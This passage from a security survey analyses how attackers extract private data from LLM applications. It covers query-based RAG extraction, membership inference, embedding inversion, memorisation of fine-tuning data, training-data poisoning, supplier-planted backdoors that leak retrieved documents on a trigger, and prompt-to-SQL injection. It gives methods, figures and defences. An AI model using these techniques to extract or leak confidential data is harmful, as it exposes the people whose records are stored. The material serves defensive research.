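An attacker can also leave out the command and ask ordinary questions. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this, the Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack (IKEA). In one example, the attacker asks how genetic disorders appear and how they are diagnosed and managed. The application answers from its documents, as its developer intended. The attacker saves the answer and asks another question.

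The difficult part is choosing questions that will extract new information from the store. IKEA starts with a set of concepts related to the store's subject but not too similar to one another. It then writes a natural question about one of them. If the application refuses to answer or gives a largely unrelated answer, IKEA becomes less likely to choose similar concepts.

After a useful answer, it looks for a new concept nearby. If q is the question, y the answer, w a possible new concept and s the cosine similarity of their embeddings, IKEA chooses the w that gives the

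lowest s(w, q), provided that s(w, y) ≥ γ × s(q, y)

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if the question and answer have a similarity of 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the new concept must have a similarity of at least 0.4 to the answer. Among the concepts that qualify, IKEA picks the one least like the question. The next question therefore stays close to material that the store probably contains but moves away from what the attacker has already asked. When the questions or answers start to repeat, or the application refuses, the program goes back to its original set of concepts.

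Wang and colleagues report that IKEA extracted over 91% of text chunks with a 96% success rate while evading input and output defences. The 91% is presumably a share of the chunks that the queries could have returned, as in LeakDojo, rather than of the whole store, because one store had 5.3 million entries. The queries contained no commands for the input detectors to find, and the answers were paraphrases, so the output filter found little copied text. They also built a substitute retrieval system from the stolen answers, and it performed almost as well as the original on test questions. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, both released in 2024.

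Zhang and colleagues later tested IKEA with newer models such as GPT-5.1 and found much lower leakage of 1–31%. But they added a command to IKEA's questions, which normally have none, and counted only text that closely matched a chunk, so their leakage figures don't measure the same thing as Wang and colleagues' figures. The coverage figures are somewhat more informative. On the scientific documents, IKEA covered about 15%, compared with 38–63% for the Pirates attack, although the added command may have affected both the searches and the answers IKEA used to choose its next question.

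*Connect the Dots* describes RAGCrawler, another attack that uses ordinary questions. It organises the information it collects into a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them, and uses gaps in the graph to choose the next question.

With either method, the attacker may not know which parts of an answer came from the store and which came from the model's training. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* addresses this by comparing the application's answers with those of an LLM that has no access to the store. A classifier trained on the differences identified the private text with over 90% accuracy when the store covered a single subject.

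These questions aren't prompt injection, because they don't make the model do anything its developer didn't authorise. A model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still answer them. If Bob learns a colleague's salary this way, the fault is that the application retrieved a record he wasn't allowed to read.

### Testing whether a document is in the store

In an attack called membership inference, the attacker only tries to find out whether the store contains a particular document. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) lists patient records, contracts and internal compliance documents as examples of documents whose presence alone can reveal something confidential. For instance, anyone who confirms that a law firm's store contains a draft merger agreement between two companies learns that the companies may be planning to merge.

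The attacker needs the document's text, or something close to it. In the general method Mu and colleagues describe, he turns the text into a query and scores how closely the answer matches the document. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, he concludes that the document is in the store. The application doesn't have to quote anything, and *E-MIA* (2026) points out that an attacker can infer a document's presence from the answers alone.

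A high score can be misleading, because the store may hold a similar document instead. For example, contracts based on the same standard template resemble each other. To deal with this, *DCMI* (2025) has an LLM write a slightly altered version of the query and uses the difference between the two results. The alteration should lower the score more for an exact match than for a document that was only similar.

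Earlier tests often needed many queries, a fixed and recognisable prompt, or a second model to supply reference answers. *Five Queries Are Enough* describes an attack that needs none of these and uses five queries per document. It relies on entailment (whether one statement follows from another), so it doesn't depend on exact wording.

An attacker may not need the original text to infer whether a system holds it. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) describes two attacks on systems that retrieve worked examples to show the model how to answer. Both attacks send the opening words of a text, at several lengths, and use the responses to calculate a score for whether the text is among the stored examples. When the attacker had only a paraphrase, they did better than three earlier attacks in many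 cases. A defence that combines the answers to several prompts substantially reduced the leakage from the second attack.

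## Recovering text from stored embeddings

An attacker who steals the vector database doesn't need to query the application. He can often read the text directly, because many systems store each chunk's text next to its embedding. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes how some organisations instead keep the text on their own servers and send only the embeddings to a hosted search service. The service returns the index numbers of the matching documents, and the organisation looks up the text itself.

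Storing text as embeddings protects it much less than it appears to. A technique called embedding inversion can often recover a short text word for word, or parts of a longer one, from its embedding.

Prompt injection seldom gives an attacker the embeddings, because the model's context contains the retrieved text itself. Inversion, which recovers text from embeddings, matters when the embeddings leak some other way, such as through a stolen backup, an exposed database or a query interface that returns them with the search results. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) also lists caches and traffic between services as places where an attacker might find them.

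### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Earlier attempts at inversion had mostly recovered loose collections of words. Morris and colleagues' program, vec2text, aims for the whole text in order. If e is the stolen embedding and E the embedding model, it looks for

the text x with the highest cos(E(x), e)

The program can't try every text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴⁴ texts of 32 tokens. Morris and colleagues therefore trained two models on texts paired with their embeddings. The first turns the stored embedding e into a rough guess at the text, which the program then embeds. The second model, the corrector, receives the guess, its embedding, e and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better guess. The program repeats the embedding and correction with each new guess.

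In one example, the hidden sentence said that the glass artist Nabo Gass was born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name and month but the wrong year (1974) and town (Erlangen), and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target embedding. The second guess had the right year but the wrong day and town. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched the sentence exactly.

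Vec2text's ability to recover exact text depends mostly on comparing the embedding of its guess with the stored embedding. After 50 rounds, it recovered 52.0% of one set of texts exactly. A version whose corrector didn't receive the guess's embedding recovered 4.2%.

The best results came from a slower search that kept several candidate guesses in each round:

| Embedding model | Average length | Exact recovery | Word overlap (out of 100) |
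|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, an open model | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84 |

An inexact reconstruction can still disclose sensitive details. Vec2text recovered 89% of the full patient names in a set of clinical notes, although it reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. The notes were cut to 32 tokens and the names were invented.

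Word overlap fell to between 52 and 65 on collections whose texts averaged about 128 tokens, the longest that Morris and colleagues tested. OpenAI's default chunk is 800 tokens. The method probably can't recover a whole chunk of that size word for word, but it might still reveal the subject and some of the names. Chat messages and short database entries are easier to recover.

### Commercial models in 2026

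Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text on two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short sentence, with 800 texts of each kind. These are the shares it recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Kind of text | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions and questions | 47.4% | 31.6% |
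| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% |

A more thorough attack would probably do better, because this one made at most five corrections and kept only one guess at a time. The health questions may have been easy to recover because many follow a set form, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack without the embeddings, so they can't tell how much of the recovered text a language model could have guessed without them. They also didn't count recovered names or numbers, the details that would matter most to an attacker looking for internal data.

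To invert stolen embeddings, an attacker has to know which embedding model produced them and be able to query it. He also needs texts paired with their embeddings from that model, which he can make from any public collection. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding five million 70-token passages with OpenAI's model cost $35 in 2023. Elaasar and Lopes took about 62 hours on five GPUs to train the two models that invert OpenAI's newer embeddings. An attacker only has to do this work once to invert any number of embeddings from the same model.

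The embedding model is also fairly easy to identify. Morris and colleagues point out that developers tend to use the same few models, and the length of the vectors narrows the choice further. In these tests, OpenAI's newer model produced 1,536 numbers per text and Mistral's produced 1,024.

### Embeddings from an unknown model

Vec2text doesn't work if the attacker can't identify or query the company's embedding model, because he can't embed his guesses. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that some information leaks anyway. Its method, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the vector space of a different model that the attacker can query. He needs a large set of vectors, but only has to know that they represent text in, say, English.

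The method needs no text for which the attacker has both vectors. It relies on different embedding models largely agreeing about which texts are similar, so that their vectors form similar shapes. Someone could line up two unlabelled maps of the same country in much the same way, by matching the coastlines. Vec2vec trains its translator towards these goals:

- Translated vectors should be hard to distinguish from genuine vectors of the known model. A second network learns to tell them apart, and the translator learns to fool it.
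- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
- Any two vectors should be about as similar after translation as before.

In a test with two open models, GTE and GTR, 91% of the translated vectors were closer to the correct GTR vector than to any of the 8,191 others. When Jha and colleagues dropped either the second or the third goal, the rate fell to zero. The full method, trained on encyclopedia text and search questions, scored only 12% on patient records.

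Jha and colleagues then applied an existing inversion method to the translated vectors of 50 Enron emails. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed some information about 80% of the emails. This is a lenient measure, and the output did not closely match the original text. For instance, an email about an expense report awaiting approval came out as a garbled phrase about an upcoming expense statement. An attacker could learn what an email was about and perhaps a name in it, but could rarely quote it.

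Vec2vec also needs a lot of vectors. With a million from the unknown model, it matched 92% of texts correctly in a separate test. With 50,000 it matched 81%, and with 10,000 only 1%. A small company's store may therefore be too small for this attack. The main experiments also made the attack easier by training on vectors of the same kind of text from both models. An attacker who has stolen embeddings of engineering reports, for example, might have no similar text to embed.

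These limits may not last. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* presents its results as a lower bound, and *mini-vec2vec* (2025) attempts the same alignment with simpler, linear transformations.

### Customers who share an index

Text can also leak between customers without inversion. A software company may put all its customers' document chunks in one vector index and rely on the application to restrict each search to the right customer's data. If a search omits that restriction, one customer's question can retrieve another's documents as readable text.

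OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, describes such a leak as an example scenario in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* but reports no actual case. A shared index without working restrictions also lets one customer plant instructions for another customer's assistant to retrieve.

OWASP makes four recommendations:

- Use a vector store that enforces permissions, and strictly partition the data of different groups.
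- Accept documents only from verified sources, and check the store regularly for hidden instructions and poisoned data.
- Review data from different sources before combining it, and label it so that the system can control access.
- Keep detailed logs of searches that nobody can alter afterwards.

Partitioning is the most direct way to address the risk of a shared index. It doesn't protect the embeddings from the hosting company or from someone who steals a full backup. OWASP lists embedding inversion as a risk but doesn't recommend adding noise or using encryption.

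Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, reports that the entry dropped from eighth place to ninth in OWASP's 2026 list, with its scope unchanged. OWASP weights a practitioner vote three times as heavily as incident data, so the drop is poor evidence that such leaks have become rarer.

### What protection costs the search

A company that wants to hide the text but keep the search needs vectors that still show which texts are similar. Morris and colleagues tested random noise as a way to do this. They replaced each embedding E(x) with

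E(x) + λε

where ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ sets the amount of noise. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. For the reconstructed text they used BLEU, a score out of 100 for matching sequences of words.

| Noise (λ) | Search quality | Reconstruction |
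|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise at λ = 0.01 reduced search quality by 2% and the reconstruction score by 87%. Noise at λ = 0.1 made the search unusable. GTR-base, the model in this test, turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers. If that vector has length 1, a typical number in it is about 0.036, so noise of 0.1 is nearly three times as large.

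The middle setting may offer less protection than it appears to, because Morris and colleagues trained vec2text only on clean embeddings. They acknowledge that training it on noisy ones might restore some of its accuracy. Noise that leaves the search working also leaves the subject of each text exposed. Anyone who knows the embedding model can embed a phrase such as "planned redundancies" and look for the closest stolen vectors, just as the application would.

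Encrypting the database on disk doesn't affect search quality, because the software compares the same vectors after decrypting them. This protects a stolen disk or backup unless the thief also gets the key, but it doesn't stop an intruder who can query the running database, or a hosting company that performs the search itself. Mu and colleagues list homomorphic encryption among the defences for RAG. It allows a server to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a host could in principle compute the similarities without learning the vectors. An exact calculation would leave the ranking unchanged, but schemes that round their results could reorder documents with nearly equal scores. The main drawback is the extra computing time.

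A company could also apply the same secret rotation to every vector. This preserves all the cosine similarities, so the search results stay the same. For example, a quarter turn changes (3, 4) and (4, 3) into (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), which still have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Vec2text should fail on rotated vectors because the attacker's own embeddings of the same text no longer match them.

But vec2vec uses those unchanged similarities, so a rotated store should be no harder for it than a store from any other unknown model. An attacker who knows the original embedding model could also calculate the rotation from enough texts and their rotated vectors. For vectors of 768 numbers, 768 suitable pairs would be enough. An attacker who can email the company can supply the texts himself, though he would still have to work out which stolen vector belongs to which email.

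Discarding information would give stronger protection but is more likely to harm search. Elaasar and Lopes suggest testing shorter vectors as a defence but did not measure their effect. A company could instead remove names before embedding documents, but users could then no longer search by name. Bodea and colleagues similarly note that when a search depends on personal information, protection may have to come after retrieval.

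Morris et al. conclude that embeddings need the same care as the text they represent. Elaasar and Lopes reach the same conclusion and include the rules on how long to keep them. If a company deletes a customer's messages but leaves their embeddings in the index, someone may still be able to recover the text.

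## Extracting the data a model was fine-tuned on

Fine-tuning only adjusts a model's weights, so the model doesn't store its training documents or their embeddings. It may still reproduce parts of those documents, and someone who can question it may be able to extract those parts without stealing a database.

### How a text ends up in the weights

During fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a training text. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next more likely. For a reply r, an instruction i and any earlier conversation c, it reduces a quantity called the loss:

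loss = −log P(r | c, i)

Here P is the probability of the whole reply, the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a reply contains an insurance policy number, and the model gives the number's first token a probability of 1%. That token adds 4.6 to the loss, using natural logarithms. If training raises the probability to 90%, the token adds only 0.1.

General knowledge of English lets the model predict most of the words around the number, but not the number itself. Training can reduce the loss on the number only by making it more likely after this particular text, which amounts to memorising it. The loss is calculated the same way for confidential facts as for useful ones.

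Some fine-tuning programs calculate the loss on the user's messages as well as the replies. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes calculating it only on the replies as standard practice. But *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that several open-source training programs include the user's messages by default. A company that fine-tunes a model on support chats may therefore also be training it to reproduce what customers typed.

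Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in the training set. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on scientific papers from 2023, which could not have been in the 2019 model's original training data. They kept the size of the training set constant but repeated each text up to 20 times. They then had each model write 1,000 samples and ran plagiarism-detection software on them. When they adjusted all the weights of the smallest model and repeated each text 20 times, more than half of its samples paraphrased a training text. Near-perfect matches appeared from five repetitions upwards.

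Training for more epochs (passes through the data) has a similar effect. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, extraction improved for seven or eight epochs and then levelled off.

Larger models also tend to memorise more. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 and tried to recover people's email addresses in five guesses. After fine-tuning, the success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower than before for the model with 3 billion parameters, but 4.8 points higher for the 7-billion model and 13.8 points higher for the 14-billion model.

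Distinctive strings are useful for measuring memorisation because a model is unlikely to produce them by chance. Researchers plant these strings, called canaries, in the training data and later check whether the model can complete them. Canaries can still be hard to extract, because a single wrong token prevents an exact match.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Many organisations use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, or adapter. If W₀ is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned version is

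W = W₀ + αBA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The number r, called the rank, is small. With d and k both 4,096 and r = 16, the program trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%.

Wang and Li found almost no plagiarism in samples from LoRA models, whatever the model's size or the number of repetitions. Full fine-tuning scored somewhat higher on the task, so the LoRA models might have memorised less partly because they learned less. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA reduced memorisation even though its accuracy was similar to that of full fine-tuning on every model tested.

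This is good evidence that LoRA lowers the risk, but not that it removes it. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorisation rises with the adapter's rank before levelling off. Wang and Li's attack was also fairly weak, since it gave the model only a start marker and collected the output. Someone who knows a colleague's name can instead ask about that person.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. Wang and Li report that earlier researchers found the most memorisation when they trained only the model's final layer. In Wang and Li's own tests, a similar method produced almost none. The earlier work measured how often an attacker could tell that a text was in the training set, whereas Wang and Li looked for copied or paraphrased text. The methods also differed slightly, because Wang and Li trained two additional layers.

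### One set of weights for every reader

Each training document changes many of the same weights, and the changes add up, so the weights have no list of permitted readers. The application can leave a retrieved chunk out of the context when Bob logs in, but it can't switch off the changes that HR's documents made to the weights. Deleting the original file later doesn't change the weights.

Checking the answers doesn't solve this. A data-loss-prevention tool searches outgoing text for patterns such as card numbers, but Bhatt and colleagues point out that it can't determine whether an answer came from training data that Bob isn't allowed to read. The same sentence about pay might come from a public handbook or a confidential HR file. Their solution is to give a model only to people who may read everything in its training set.

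A model can also reveal information from a document without copying its text. If HR's files show that the company offers larger raises to staff who threaten to leave, a model that has learned this pattern might advise Bob to mention a rival offer. Searching the answer for copied sentences would miss the leak.

### What ordinary questions extract

Early extraction research focused on pretraining data, the large general datasets on which developers first train their models. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker could generate many samples from a model and pick out the ones that were probably memorised. Nasr and colleagues extracted pretraining data from ChatGPT in 2023. Companies' fine-tuning datasets are usually much smaller, and researchers have only recently begun to test them as thoroughly.

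Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, measured what an attacker could extract by asking a fine-tuned model for sample questions on chosen topics. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,040 question-and-answer pairs from one of two public collections of mathematics and coding problems. The attacker knew the general subject and saw only the model's answers, and used a list of about 400 topics to collect an average of 100 answers per topic.

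The models reproduced at most 0.5% of the training questions almost word for word before fine-tuning, and 1.2–2.4% afterwards. With Qwen2.5-14B and one of the collections, the rate rose from 0.04% to 2.38%, or from about two questions to 120. A tutoring application might well write practice questions on request, so the attacker didn't need to make the model break any rule.

They also used embeddings to count questions with the same meaning but different wording. By this measure, the fine-tuned models reproduced 2.3–4.2% of the questions, 1.4 to 2.3 times as many as by the word-for-word measure. However, this measure can also count a question whose numbers have changed. That might still be a real leak of a mathematics problem, but a salary with the wrong number wouldn't tell Bob much.

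An attacker may care more about the value of the data than its exact wording. Furukawa and Oprea extracted questions from the fine-tuned models, had the same models answer them, and trained copies on the questions and answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the copy's similarity to the reference answers rose from 24.0 to 30.3 out of 100, compared with 32.5 for the model being copied. However, they selected the extracted questions closest to the real training set, which an attacker couldn't have done.

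### Finding one person's details

Bob may want to know something about a particular colleague. In their study of personal data, Furukawa and Oprea tested this with medical and legal conversations from Reddit, to which they added invented names, email addresses, cities and dates of birth. They put these details in the assistant's replies, where the training loss applies directly, and repeated some of them in several conversations. Both choices probably made extraction easier than from a typical set of company documents.

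The attacker starts a sentence about a named person and looks for the most likely ending. He can see the probabilities of possible next tokens, which some APIs provide but an ordinary chat window does not. A common city may be a likely ending for anybody, so the attack, called COVA, compares two scores for cities and dates of birth:

score = log P(detail | text naming the person) − log P(detail | text naming nobody)

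For example, if the model gives Chicago a probability of 5% with or without the person's name in the text, Chicago's score is 0. If Tulsa rises from 0.1% to 2% when the text includes the name, its score is log 20, or about 3.0. The attack then ranks Tulsa above Chicago, even though Chicago is still more likely.

These are the shares of details that COVA found within 25 guesses when the attacker knew only the name, using models fine-tuned on the medical conversations:

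| Model | Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Email address | 6.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | City | 7.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Date of birth | 0% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Email address | 5.0% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | City | 2.9% | 7.8% |

An attacker can sometimes guess an address from a name, so the increase over the "before" column is the better estimate of what the model memorised during fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned and attacked Gemini, a closed commercial model from 2025, through Google's API. Their result shows that such a model can memorise this kind of data, but they didn't attack a company's actual application.

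Knowing more about the person or the data can help the attacker. With 50 guesses, the attack on Qwen2.5-7B found 15.7% of the cities from a name alone, compared with 11.1% before fine-tuning. When the attacker also knew the usual subject and format of the training data, the attack found 22.3%, compared with 7.6% before fine-tuning. A colleague inside the company may well know both.

Someone using a chat window would do worse. Furukawa and Oprea also tried repeated random sampling, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Given only a name, it found 3.6% of the email addresses in 25 guesses, about a quarter of COVA's rate. The attacker would still have to work out which guess was right.

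### Testing whether a text was in the training set

Membership inference also works against fine-tuned models, because they tend to assign a higher probability to texts they trained on. The attacker usually needs access to these probabilities.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares a dozen methods for identifying training texts. In one of its tests, the best method identified 30% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 10% of other texts, and 5.3% when false alarms were limited to 1%.

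How much an attacker learns from this depends on how likely the text was to be in the training set before the test. Suppose he tests 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the set. At the stricter limit, he correctly flags about five and wrongly flags 99, so about 95% of the flags are wrong. If half the documents were in the set, about 84% of the flags would be right. The attack is therefore more useful for confirming a strong suspicion than for searching a large collection of documents.

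A model may still hold private information after an attempt to extract it fails. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) describes ReGap, an attack that fine-tunes the target model again. An LLM invents examples in the right format, and ReGap keeps those whose answers the target assigns high probability, then trains a low-rank adapter on them. Although the examples contained none of the correct answers, the attack raised recovery of the original private facts by 6–21 percentage points across six GPT-2, OPT and Qwen3 models. Bob can't do this from a chat window, but anyone who can fine-tune the company's model might be able to.

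### What injection adds

A command to repeat retrieved text can work well because the model can copy the text from its context. Fine-tuning data isn't in the context, so a command can only change how likely the model is to generate what it has memorised.

Zhang and colleagues tested direct commands of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 general questions and answers. One command recovered 9.1% of the questions exactly, and a differently worded one recovered 4.6%. These rates are higher than those for Furukawa and Oprea's topic requests, but the two studies used different data, numbers of attempts and measures, so they don't show how much more a command extracts than plain questioning. Zhang and colleagues gave no rate for the model before fine-tuning, so some of the matches may have been lucky guesses at short, common questions.

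One obstacle is that the model learned the questions as text in the user's turn, while the attacker sees only what the model writes in the assistant's turn. Zhang and colleagues found that the words likely to follow "Please" had quite different probabilities in the two turns. The model can therefore have memorised a question and still be unlikely to repeat it in a reply.

An outsider using indirect injection could send an email that asks Alice's fine-tuned assistant for something it learned in training, but he might get only one reply, without token probabilities. The experiments by Furukawa and Oprea and by Zhang and colleagues relied on many attempts or on seeing probabilities, and neither team used indirect injection to extract fine-tuning data from a deployed product. The attack is possible in principle, especially if the outsider wants one fact that the model has memorized well, but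 these experiments did not measure its success rate.

### Poisoning the training data

An attacker who can contribute to the training set can make extraction easier. Many companies collect conversations from users or staff to train on. In their crowdsourcing study, Furukawa and Oprea had one contributor submit ordinary questions and answers, along with extra examples in which someone asks for a question on some topic and the reply is one of the contributor's own questions. These examples look harmless, but they train the model to answer such requests with questions from its training set, including ones that other people contributed.

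Planting 50 examples among about 5,000 raised Qwen2.5-14B's near-verbatim extraction rate from 2.38% to 8.84%. Across eight combinations of model and data, planting 100 examples multiplied the extraction rate by 1.1 to 4.6. When the attacker could only chat with a hosted model whose conversations later became training data, the rate for Qwen2.5-14B rose to 3.49%.

Filtering the contributions didn't help much. The best of four detectors found 39% of the planted examples, and most of the examples it flagged weren't planted. Calculating the loss only on the replies reduced the leakage of questions, but poisoning still increased that leakage in most tests.

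### Backdoors in the base model

The supplier of a model can do more, because it controls the training that comes before the company's own. It can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested a backdoor for stealing fine-tuning data:

1. The supplier trains a model to respond to a secret command by repeating a user question from its training data that begins with a given word.
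2. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on its own data and puts it online.
3. The supplier sends the command with common opening words and collects thousands of answers for each.

The model learned the habit on the supplier's data, but after the company's fine-tuning it returned the company's questions instead. With Qwen2.5-7B, the backdoor raised exact recovery from 9.1% to 39.6%. Without prior knowledge of the data, the attacker recovered at most 76.3% of 5,000 questions. When the attacker knew all the real opening words and how often each occurred, the rate reached 94.9%.

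A company could check a model for a backdoor by giving it similar commands before using it. This worked when the secret command was an ordinary sentence, because a reworded version also recovered unusually many questions. It failed when the secret command was nonsense, because a plain request recovered only 6.2% of the questions, little more than from a clean model, while the nonsense command recovered 35.9%.

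The highest figures probably don't represent the usual risk. In tests of this kind of attack, Furukawa and Oprea recovered only 0.2–4.5% of the questions, and in half of the tests the backdoored model leaked less than a clean one. They fine-tuned for three epochs and collected roughly 40,000 answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned for five and collected 2,000 answers for each of dozens or hundreds of words. The data and the wording of the requests also differed. Both results required a malicious supplier, so getting models from a trusted source protects directly against this attack.

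*RAGLeak*, from October 2026, describes a backdoor that steals retrieved documents instead of fine-tuning data. The supplier trains the generator, the model that writes the answers, to output the retrieved text in encoded form whenever the user's question contains a certain emoji. The attacker then decodes the output with another LLM. Questions without the emoji get normal answers.

In tests on three models of about 3 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 58–100% of the time. An output filter that looked for copied text had almost no effect on it, although the same filter stopped every attempt by an earlier backdoor that repeated documents openly. After further fine-tuning on clean data, the attack still succeeded 54–100% of the time.

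An attack counted as successful if its textual-overlap score was above 0.5. This overstates the attack's effect on source code, because clean models passed that threshold in 40–44% of the code tests. They almost never did on medical conversations and company emails, so those results are more convincing. The supplier also used LoRA to plant the backdoor, so a small adapter from an untrusted source can carry this risk too. The backdoor can only encode what the search returns. *RAGLeak* states that its tests don't cover the full range of access controls on document stores.

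### Does fine-tuning make a model easier to inject?

Fine-tuning might make a model more or less resistant to injection. *RAGLeak* cites earlier work for its claim that fine-tuning can reduce compliance, and its main experiments don't compare the same model before and after fine-tuning. Ordinary injection succeeded in 3–10% of the paper's medical tests and 32–58% of its email tests, so a model fine-tuned for the task can remain vulnerable.

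Fine-tuning could plausibly weaken a model's resistance to injection instead. The new training could overwrite the model's tendency to treat tool output as information rather than as instructions, particularly if none of the new examples contains an injection. Neither RAGLeak's results nor the extraction studies establish that this happens. To find out, a company would have to run the same injection tests on its model before and after fine-tuning.

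### Cleaning the data first

Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, so a company can remove duplicate passages before training. Wang and Li's results suggest that this would help most with full fine-tuning. Bhatt and colleagues note that removing duplicates offers no formal guarantee. It may also miss a fact that many documents express in different words, such as a planned merger that a team discusses in dozens of emails.

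Scrubbing replaces personal details with placeholders. Furukawa and Oprea tried Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source tool, on their medical and legal conversations. It left nearly half of the location mentions unmasked and sometimes mistook medication quantities for dates of birth. Models trained on the scrubbed text learned to write placeholders themselves. In tasks such as editing a letter, which required personal details the user had supplied, only 64.3% of the medical replies and 84.8% of the legal ones contained no placeholders.

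Scrubbing also works poorly for much internal data. A pay policy or an acquisition plan may contain no personal details, and Bhatt and colleagues point out that the content as a whole may be sensitive.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

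P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, including a record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e, about 2.7. If a model trained without Alice's record had a 1% chance of stating her salary, a model trained with it would have at most a 2.7% chance.

The guarantee fades when many records contain the same secret. Suppose k emails discuss a planned merger. Adding them to the training set one at a time can multiply the probability by e^ε at each step, so the limit for all of them is

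e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

With ε = 1 and k = 50, the limit is e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit this large hardly restricts anything. The guarantee for single emails no longer rules out the model revealing the merger, though the model won't necessarily do so. To keep the limit at e for all 50 emails, the company would need ε = 0.02 for each one.

Lower values of ε usually make the model less useful. The common method, DP-SGD, caps each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise. Its guarantee usually allows a small chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues tested DP-SGD against their backdoor using mathematics problems. Without DP-SGD, the attacker's outputs matched 50.9% of the training text on average, by a measure of matching opening words, and the model solved 14.0% of the test problems. With ε = 4, the match fell to 0.9%, but the model solved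 only 1.2%. Even with ε = 100, it solved only 4.6%. Better settings might preserve more accuracy, but protecting 50 related emails at ε = 0.02 each would require far more noise than any of these tests used.

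## Lookup tools and the permissions they run with

Fine-tuning mixes every department's documents into one set of weights, while a lookup tool leaves them in their original database or mailbox. Each record there can keep its own list of permitted readers. Whether that list protects the record depends on whose account the tool uses to fetch it.

### The tool-call loop

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, examined an early version of the loop. They built a job-listing site with a chatbot that could search the site's database, using LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to other software. When a user asks for the five best-paid jobs in London, the chatbot works like this:

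1. LangChain puts the question into a template, along with a description of the database's tables.
2. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. LangChain makes it stop there, because otherwise it would go on to invent the result.
3. LangChain runs the query on the database.
4. LangChain adds the resulting rows to the context and calls the model again to write the answer.

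The simpler version of the chatbot allows one query per question. The other version is an agent that can respond to each result by writing another query.

Users reach the database only through LangChain, which logs in with an account the developer chose. On the test site, that account could read and change every table, and a plain request for the whole table of users worked in all 30 trials with GPT-3.5.

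Pedro and colleagues then added a rule to the prompt telling the model to return only the logged-in user's records. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a record whose user ID was both 2 and 1, which matched nothing. But the rule was only more text for the model to interpret, and user 1 could get past it by claiming to be user 2.

These success rates are out of date. Even at the time of the study, GPT-4 required more elaborate attack prompts than the other six models. But a database still returns data according to the permissions of the account that sends the query, whichever model wrote it.

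### Whose permissions the query uses

The simplest choice for a developer is a service account, which belongs to the application rather than to a person. Everyone's questions reach the database through the same account, so the database can't distinguish Bob's from the finance director's.
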